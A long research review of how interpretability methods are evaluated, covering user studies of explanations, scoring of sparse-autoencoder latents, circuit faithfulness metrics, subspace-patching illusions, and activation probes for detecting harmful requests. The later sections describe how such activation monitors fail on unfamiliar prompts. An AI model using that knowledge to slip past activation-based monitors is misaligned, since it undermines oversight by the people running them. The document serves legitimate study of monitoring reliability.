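A person can say that an explanation is clear or that they feel they understand the model, but only their prediction of what the model will do with a new input can be checked against the model.

An explanation can be clear and true, and make readers feel they understand a program, yet still leave them wrong about what it will do. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) gives the example of a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. Suppose a reader sees that the program labelled "I like it!" positive, with the word "like" highlighted. The explanation is clear, and it is true because the program does rely on that word. The reader now feels they understand the program and predicts that it will label "Wasn't good..." negative. The program labels it positive because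 it handles contractions badly.

### Two experiments from 2020

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people 24 photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each plate's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. The explanation was four photographs of similar plates for half the plates, and a list of ingredients the AI had recognised for the other half.

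In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions, and they were right 64% of the time whether the explanations used photographs or ingredient lists. When asked which AI they would prefer to use, 62% chose the one that showed photographs. In the second experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation and made their own decisions. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, even though when the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with photographs. They did not feel that they understood one kind of explanation better than the other.

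Buçinca and colleagues think the preference reversed because predicting an AI forces people to study its explanations, while people making their own decisions can skip them. Consistent with this, 8 of the 11 people in a small follow-up preferred the photographs when they thought aloud while making decisions, which also makes people pay attention.

The prediction score of 64% is hard to interpret. Participants knew the true fat content of each plate, so anyone who assumed the AI would always be right would have scored about 75%. The study also had no group that made predictions without seeing explanations.

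Hase and Bansal avoided both problems in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They chose test items so that the model was wrong on half of them, and they measured each person's accuracy before and after adding explanations. Their 32 students made 2,166 predictions about two neural networks, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000. In some tests, the students predicted the model's output on new inputs. In others, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the model's output on an edited version of that input.

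Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found two clear gains. LIME, which lists the features that counted most for or against a prediction, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points. Comparisons with a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points. Both estimates have margins of error of about 9 points. The paper's main tables contain 20 such estimates, so chance alone would produce about one significant result.

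The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. A combination of four methods was among the best rated but had no clear effect on accuracy. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, which suggests at most a weak link between ratings and prediction.

### Newer studies

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a similar gap with explanations written by a language model. They asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. It fell for one of the seven kinds of follow-up question and did not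 change for another, although Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent. A language model given the same task matched the people's predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers, so it would be a poor substitute for people in this kind of test.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured felt understanding, prediction and the ability to state the model's rule in the same 200 people. Participants predicted whether a simulated AI would put a jagged line in class A or class B. The AI's rule was that a peak at one place meant A and a valley there meant B. The line had many similar peaks and valleys, so people needed a heatmap to know where to look. The researchers shifted the heatmap by different amounts for different groups, so that for some it covered only part of the right place. After 20 practice rounds with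 feedback, each person made 20 predictions without the heatmap.

| Overlap of heatmap with the right place | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood the AI | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% | 14 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 40% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 37% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would score 50%. A fourth group, with 85% overlap, scored 62.5%, too close to the top group's score to establish a difference. In the bottom row, more than a third of people felt they understood an AI that their group could hardly predict. People's ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the heatmap was fully correct, and in most cases almost not at all when it wasn't. So the ratings were informative only when the explanation was good, and a researcher studying a real model usually can't verify whether it is.

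Some people also predicted the decisions well without correctly stating the rule. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the decisions with a fully correct heatmap, only 12 named the rule and 9 named a wrong one. Some may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words.

Schuff and colleagues asked 200 people how predictable they found the review program. Explanations changed how predictable it seemed but not how well people predicted it. Adding randomness to the program made their predictions worse without making it seem less predictable. With only 25 people per condition, the study could have missed small effects. People's ratings of predictability still helped to predict who would be accurate, but people who trusted the program more tended to predict it less well. A researcher who can only use a questionnaire should therefore ask how predictable a program seems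 rather than how much people trust it.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) similarly found that showing people the range of changes that would alter a decision improved their understanding of the model, but it found no difference between types of explanation in how well people could then mimic the model. Self-reports are still common. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 people, which is weak evidence that those people could predict anything better.

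None of these experiments used SAE latents, so they don't measure how often interpretability researchers fool themselves. But they show that a person's feeling of understanding a model is weak evidence that they can predict it. Researchers who label a neuron or latent by reading the texts that activate it most rely on a similar feeling.

### Why the top examples mislead

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied an early Google language model in this way in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). For neuron 221 in its last layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and probably given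 the neuron the wrong label.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction, but only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

Suppose BERT places sentences on a flat map, with similar sentences close together, and a neuron's activation is how far east a sentence lies. The ten easternmost Quora sentences will tend to be neighbours, so they will probably share a topic, such as songs. Wikipedia sentences occupy a different part of the map, and the easternmost cluster there might be about dated events. Any other compass direction would give equally tidy lists. The lists show that BERT groups similar sentences together, but not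 that it uses "east" to represent a concept.

The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets. But some of the structure was real. For about 2% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four datasets. Top examples alone would not have revealed this. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

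SAE latents should be less vulnerable than these neurons, because a latent is inactive on most text and a researcher can sample from all the places where it is active. A researcher who reads only the top examples loses that advantage.

### Scoring latents without written explanations

A latent can have a recognisable pattern that is hard to describe in a sentence, and a bad description can make a good latent score badly. Paulo and Belrose therefore test latents without descriptions. Their rater sees five short passages, four of which activate the latent, and must pick out the intruder that doesn't. They mark the active tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four active passages come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, and the researchers repeat the test across the whole range, so the score isn't limited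 to the passages that activate the latent most strongly.

Across 105 latents from a small language model, people found the intruder 64% of the time. When the test used the strongest activations, they found it 78% of the time, so testing only those would have overstated the latents' legibility. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents much as people did, with a correlation of 0.83. But the human raters were the paper's authors, and people who had not designed the test might do worse or agree less. Dropping the description did not clearly bring automatic scores closer to human ones. In a comparison of methods, human intruder scores correlated at 0.75 with a language model's intruder scores, which use no descriptions, and at 0.77 with fuzzing scores, which do. The correlation with detection, which also uses descriptions,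 was lower, at 0.48.

Other comparisons with people are also small, partly because they take a long time. *C²R* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between GPT-5-mini and three annotators on 30 latents. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants needed 25 minutes on average to name and predict two units of an SAE for images. At that rate, one person would need about 22 hours for 105 units.

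If people and language models give similar ratings, that supports using language models, which are cheaper. It doesn't show that either has found something the network learned, since both read the same passages. For example, a random network's single-token latents should pass the intruder test easily, because the same marked word appears in four of the five passages.

### From a good description to a causal claim

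A description can also be easy to read and score well but give little information about what a neuron does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of the descriptions that OpenAI's automatic method had scored highest. They predicted activity where there was none and missed half of the cases in which the neurons were active. Within this group, higher-scoring descriptions were not more accurate.

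One reason is that, as in the "stop" example, random passages rarely contain the cases a description wrongly covers. In the paper's own example, a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that it appears in any of the five random passages used for scoring.

The researchers then tested whether the neurons carry the concepts in their descriptions. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. They replaced the values of selected neurons with their values from the prompt "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. Neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen ones, except in the tests for numbers, where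 they changed it somewhat more often.

The descriptions were a poor way to find the neurons that carried the concepts. When the researchers instead chose the same number of neurons by how closely their activity followed the concept in the test inputs, changing those neurons had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for about 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer. This is evidence against the explanation that the neurons chosen by description had little effect because the network stores each concept in many neurons.

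These were neurons in GPT-2 XL, and SAE latents may do better, as the hand-picked Arabic-script latent did.

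## Faithfulness scores for circuits

A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims is responsible for some task. The usual evidence is a causal test in which the researcher disables everything outside the circuit and checks whether the network can still do the task.

The most studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 small that Kevin Wang and colleagues published in 2023. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Roughly, some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal to ignore it, and others copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

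### Keeping the circuit and ablating the rest

A language model gives every possible next token a score, its logit. The gap $d$ between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shows how strongly the model prefers the right name. In the version that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use for this circuit,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{circuit}}]}{\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{model}}]} \times 100\%,$$

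where $d_{\text{circuit}}$ is the gap after the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, replacing its outputs with values that should not help with the prompt. These can be zeros (zero ablation), averages over a set of reference prompts (mean ablation), or values from one other prompt (resample ablation).

Many papers, including *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), also subtract the performance $m_\emptyset$ of a fully ablated model:

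$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\emptyset}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\emptyset}}.$$

This has the same form as loss recovered, and it depends on its reference point in the same way.

Suppose the full model's gap on a prompt is 3.5. A name-copying head contributes $1.5s$, where $s$ is another component's signal that a name comes next. This signal is 2 on every prompt of this type. A third component adds 0.5 on this prompt but 0 on average. The proposed circuit contains only the name-copying head.

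- With mean ablation, $s$ stays at 2 and the third component drops to 0. The gap is $1.5 \times 2 = 3$, so faithfulness is 86%.
- With zero ablation, $s$ becomes 0. The gap is 0, and so is faithfulness.

Both scores are valid measures of different abilities. Mean ablation tests whether the circuit picks the right name when the network already has the information that a name comes next, while zero ablation also tests whether the circuit can determine that a name comes next.

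The ablation method can also make a large difference to a real circuit's faithfulness score. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored Wang's circuit at 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation.

### How far the choices move the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into an ablation, including the replacement value, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to treat token positions separately. They reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two made the same choices.

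Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores, while ablating at every token position gave lower ones. Wang's team had described the circuit as specific connections at specific positions. The ablation that best matches this description gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit typically favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

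The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 98%, while averaging the two ratios, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which also gave the lower of the two scores for their circuit. Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts, so the average can be good even when the circuit and the model behave differently on many prompts.

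Knowing the network's algorithm does not remove the problem. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from programs instead of trained. One of them outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". A connection in this model carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

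Earlier researchers had tested three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms used resample ablation, and all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the resample-ablation circuit instead and made all three work on single connections, each could recover that circuit perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation.

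### Attempts to standardise or replace the score

One response is to improve the scoring procedure. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark gives researchers common tasks and scoring rules, and InterpBench provides small models with known circuits. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports results for several ablations instead of one and adds other measures, such as whether the search finds similar circuits on different data samples.

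Faithfulness scores can favour the wrong circuit even when they are computed by the same procedure. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four search algorithms on four language-model tasks. It measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's, then checked how often the circuit gave the right kind of answer on new prompts, which for most tasks meant the model's own answer. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13–24% of pairs with resample ablation, depending on the algorithm, and in 38–44% with zero ablation.

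When scores based on resample ablation misranked two circuits, the preferred circuit was worse by only 1–2 percentage points on average. The check on new prompts also used resample ablation, so it is a proxy too. With zero ablation, the errors could be larger. For one algorithm, the preferred circuit in misranked pairs was worse by nearly 12 points on average.

Geng and colleagues suspected that ablation gives the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. They selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the original values on some of the ablated connections, which reversed the wrong preference in 96 pairs. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, so some of these reversals may be due to chance, but the same set also had to work on new prompts.

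Zhang and colleagues, largely the same team, propose also testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. Wang's circuit, which scored 0.956, reproduced only 15% of them. The task has two possible answers, so the circuit gave the right name on the other 85%. Adding heads at 63 positions raised the share of mistakes it reproduced to 75% on new prompts and barely affected agreement on the prompts the model got right. The original circuit therefore explains much of how GPT-2 succeeds at this task but little of why it fails, which may matter more for safety work.

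Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests the explanation as well as the circuit. If a researcher claims that a component detects even numbers, replacing its value for one even number with its value for another should not change the model's behavior. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained to be easy to interpret, but it still relies on mean ablation because even one part of causal scrubbing proved much harder to satisfy in early experiments.

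### Many explanations with perfect scores

A perfect score would not establish that a circuit is the only one that works, or how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

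They first ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neuron's values. They found an average of 536 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm. XOR can be computed in several ways, for instance as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The researchers took two such algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match by replacing those neurons' values with values from another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

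As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the search that began with circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four gates. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

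These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a connection that hardly matters, and XOR has just four distinct inputs, so the data rule out few interpretations. But two different algorithms passed the same causal test with perfect scores, so the test can't be used to choose between them.

Language models also have many circuits for one task, though the mechanisms behind these may differ less. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the text. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, and even between repeated runs on the same kind of token. Yet circuits found on rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of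 the circuits' performance. When the team applied the same method to small transformers known to use two different mechanisms, it distinguished the two.

Makou and colleagues also found that a common scoring shortcut raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The shortcut keeps all the outgoing connections of each selected component instead of only the selected connections.

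A high causal score therefore supports the claim that certain components are enough to produce a behaviour on the tested inputs, but it is much weaker evidence about which algorithm they carry out. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that several explanations can each be valuable if they help people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics.

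That comparison suits Makou's interchangeable circuits better than the XOR networks. Unlike the two versions of mechanics, which always make the same predictions, two circuits that agree on the test prompts may disagree on other prompts. The reply also works better for predicting answers to similar prompts, where either circuit may be good enough, than for removing a behaviour, which requires finding every pathway that can produce it.

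### Changing behaviour through a dormant pathway

Researchers also test individual directions in activation space. In subspace patching, they run the model on one prompt but replace the part of its activation along a direction $v$ with the corresponding part from another prompt:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v,$$

where $v$ has length one. If the model then behaves as if some concept had changed, it is tempting to conclude that the model represents the concept along $v$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong.

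Their smallest example takes a number $x$, computes the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which ignores the working unit, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. The information about the input came from the first unit and affected the output through the second. Patching either unit alone would have left the output unchanged.

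Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. To find where the model represents which name comes first, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They searched an MLP layer, a block of neurons that processes each token position separately, and the residual stream after it. Wang's team had found that this MLP layer contributes little. The table gives the reduction in the logit gap. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

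| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three results were similar. In the MLP layer, the learned direction had a large effect, but replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. The team found such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They expect the problem in any unused MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

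### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It argues that these directions reflect how the network represents information, and that a good method should find them. It also argues that the working unit in the small example would also fail the test of removing the disconnected part. The unit's direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, contains a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and patching along what remains, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

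This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length, but the patching formula requires a direction of length one. If the remainder is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 and the working unit passes. The suspicious direction then passes too, because the network has a single output and both remainders point the same way. The small example therefore can't show whether the test is sound.

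Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. They point out that a shift in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would cut the logit gap by about 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the gap is still the better measure, since several components often contribute to the same task and three with this much effect would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment on factual recall in which Makelov's team trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts.

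Both groups found that GPT-2 represents the order of the names with a strong direction in the residual stream after the same layer, and both think the MLP layer contributes little. They disagree about whether the weak result in the MLP layer is a false discovery or no discovery. A researcher who looked only at the logit gap could have been misled either way.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why patching a learned direction so often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it. The paper proves that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In Makelov's small network, patching the suspicious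 direction changes the output by +4, the direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ by −4, and the third unit by +4, for a total of +4.

Training that rewards a larger effect will select parts like these. On a film-review task with a small Qwen model, DAS learned a direction just before the output that moved the answer three times as far as changing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of changing the entire input instead of producing the largest possible effect, and most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

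They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation, which requires no training. That comparison would have exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2, but it can't show whether the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider that possibility unlikely but do not rule it out.

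## Detecting concepts: sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Unlike causal scores, which describe a network's internals, a practical task has a right answer outside the network. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with hard problems such as catching deception, they should already make something new possible. The team wanted a task that anyone could state without mentioning interpretability, so they chose detecting a concept from a model's activations, for example, whether a user is asking for help with something harmful.

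Detection tasks have labels, so a researcher can count the errors. They also matter for monitoring, because a company needs little extra compute to run a simple classifier on activations its model already produces. Researchers also had a specific reason to expect SAEs to do well.

### The case for probing latents

The standard tool is a linear probe, which predicts that the concept is present if a weighted sum of the activation's entries, $w \cdot x + b$, is high enough. A probe that uses every entry is called dense. An activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 entries, so with 100 training examples a dense probe can fit almost any labels, including random ones, and can easily learn patterns that occur in the training data only by chance.

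An SAE probe, as in SAEBench's sparse probing, uses only the $k$ latents that best separate examples with and without the concept. With $k = 16$, training sets 17 numbers, which are 16 weights and a bias. If the latents represent real concepts, such a probe should ignore accidental patterns in the training data and keep working on unfamiliar text.

SAE probes are also at a disadvantage because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the activation. Researchers therefore expected dense probes to perform better when training data was plentiful and clean, but hoped SAE probes would perform better when it was scarce or noisy.

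### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on the 113 yes-or-no datasets that SAEBench later adopted as sae-probes. The tasks included telling whether a headline had run on the front page and whether a name belonged to a basketball player. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and public SAEs, and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

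Their comparison simulates a practitioner choosing from a set of tools. They trained five ordinary methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and kept whichever had the highest AUROC on validation data. They recorded its AUROC on separate test data, then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates. The change in test AUROC measures what SAE probes add for someone who already has the other tools. Choosing the method on the test data would be misleading, because adding even a useless method could then raise the score but never lower it.

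With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the problem harder in four ways:

- They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- They made one class as rare as 5% of the data.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- On eight tasks, they changed the test text, for instance by translating it or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

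SAE probes did not improve average performance under any of these conditions. With flipped labels and changed text, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both cases.

In one failure, the task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and the best latent was described as "mentions of living rooms". Its AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase. The description was reasonable for the texts anyone would have checked, but it suggested a more general concept than the latent detected.

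The team also asked a language model to rank the latents by relevance so they could drop the ones that looked spurious. On two tasks this raised AUROC on the changed text by 0.024 and 0.052, only a small part of what the probes had lost. Most of the loss came from sensible-looking latents that stopped working on the changed text.

### Stronger baselines and newer SAEs

Several early results had favoured SAEs, but in a post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels say that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they worked harder on the baseline. On datasets with many wrong labels, for example, SAE probes seemed to win until the team stopped choosing the winner by test score.

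The clearest case involves evidence spread over a whole text. The main experiments used only the last token's activation, and SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the team instead used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, SAE probes won on 19.6% of the datasets they tried. But the baselines still used only the last token, so the team trained a dense probe that learns one direction to weight the tokens and another to score them. With that probe among the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

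A weak baseline may explain why Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024. Their baseline used the highest value of each entry of the raw activation over a text, a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly. A single entry usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum doesn't mean much either. The Anthropic result also came from only one dataset.

Better reconstruction did not clearly lead to better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the basic ReLU SAE to Matryoshka. Newer designs generally reconstruct better at the same L0, but their probes were at most slightly better, and the trend was not statistically significant. A team choosing designs by the usual plot of fidelity against sparsity would have seen steady improvement on that plot but little in concept detection.

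SAEs with a higher L0 (more active latents) gave better probes. This fits the argument that most public SAEs are too sparse, but the probes may also have improved because a higher L0 preserves more of the activation.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues studied a single task in more depth. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, some harmful and some harmless, and tested them on new prompts from the same sources and on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Both test sets included disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The disguises in the second test set did not appear in the training prompts.

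The dense probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training sources and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent matched it, even on the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts from the same sources, but did clearly worse on prompts from the unfamiliar sources. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

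Using only a few latents might have caused the problem. To check, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which includes every active latent. The table shows how far this probe's AUROC fell below that of a probe trained on the original activation.

| Prompts | Public SAE | SAE further trained on chat |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New prompts, same sources | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
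| Unfamiliar sources | 0.048 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the reconstruction was almost as good as the original. On unfamiliar ones, the public SAE's AUROC fell to about 0.95, which means the probe would wrongly rank about one in 20 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, instead of one in 1,000. Smith and colleagues conclude that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. But the information could still be there and just be harder to learn, since many directions separate the training prompts almost perfectly and the probe may have learned the wrong one. Training a probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

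In March 2025 the team announced that it would give lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. It suggested that the field had invested too much in them, but it kept them as a tool. It recommended that others spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on the flaws that limit SAEs in practical tasks.

### How far a lost comparison counts

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that these probing experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations well. On this view, even a perfect SAE, with a latent for every concept, might not give probes that generalise better than dense ones.

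This is a strong objection. Suppose a good SAE would beat a dense probe on 30% of such tasks and a poor one on 10%. Losing on one task would then multiply the odds that the SAE is good by $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$, lowering a 50% probability to about 44%. A hundred independent losses would be decisive, but the 113 datasets are not independent tests. They share the same SAEs and the same way of choosing latents, so a fault in either could affect every result.

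It does not apply equally to every result, though. A perfect SAE would reconstruct the activation exactly, so a probe on its reconstruction would perform as well as a probe on the original activation. The drop of 0.048 therefore counts against the SAE itself, whichever explanation of the drop is right.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the decision rested on more than this one task. Other attempts at practical uses, including unlearning and steering, had failed, and flaws such as absorption kept appearing. Nanda would have accepted SAE probes that came close to dense ones, but took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

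Smith and colleagues could not say why the probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, which would be a basic problem for the approach. The SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might fix. Or the SAEs may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal, so that using few latents gives no protection against those patterns.

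Later work with known concepts supports the idea that the training is at fault. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that when a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a dense probe can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Here is a small example with three concepts in two dimensions, at most two of them present at once:

$$a = (1, 0), \qquad b = (0, 1), \qquad c = (-0.8, -0.6)$$

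Suppose the training data contains only $a$ with $b$, which gives $(1, 1)$, and $b$ with $c$, which gives $(-0.8, 0.4)$. A probe that checks whether the first entry is above 0.5 will detect $a$ correctly every time on this data. But $a$ with $c$ gives $(0.2, -0.6)$, so the probe misses $a$ there. A method that uses the three directions can still find $a$, because no other pair with positive strengths produces that activation.

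Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this kind of test with 50 to 10,000 concepts. They used an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation, instead of an SAE's encoder. Given the true directions, the algorithm reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations of concepts, however many concepts there were. When it had to learn the directions, it reached 92% accuracy with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a dense probe, but did worse than the probe with more. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage for any number of concepts. Using the search with an SAE's decoder directions barely helped, so the directions themselves were wrong.

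In this setting, a correct set of directions does help a probe generalise, which Marks had doubted would hold in general. However, the label was designed to depend on a single concept, and harmful intent may be very different. On eight ordinary text datasets with Gemma-2-2B, the search method averaged 95.8%, against 95.6% for dense probes and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. The gain over dense probes is small, and these datasets do not test new combinations.

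### Harder tests of dense probes

Dense probes do less well in newer tests than DeepMind's score of 0.999 suggests. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 malicious and benign prompts from 18 datasets and tested each probe on a dataset not used to train it. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so in ordinary testing a probe can score well by recognising a dataset's style without detecting malice. On Llama-3.1-8B, the dense probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary testing to 0.912 on unseen datasets.

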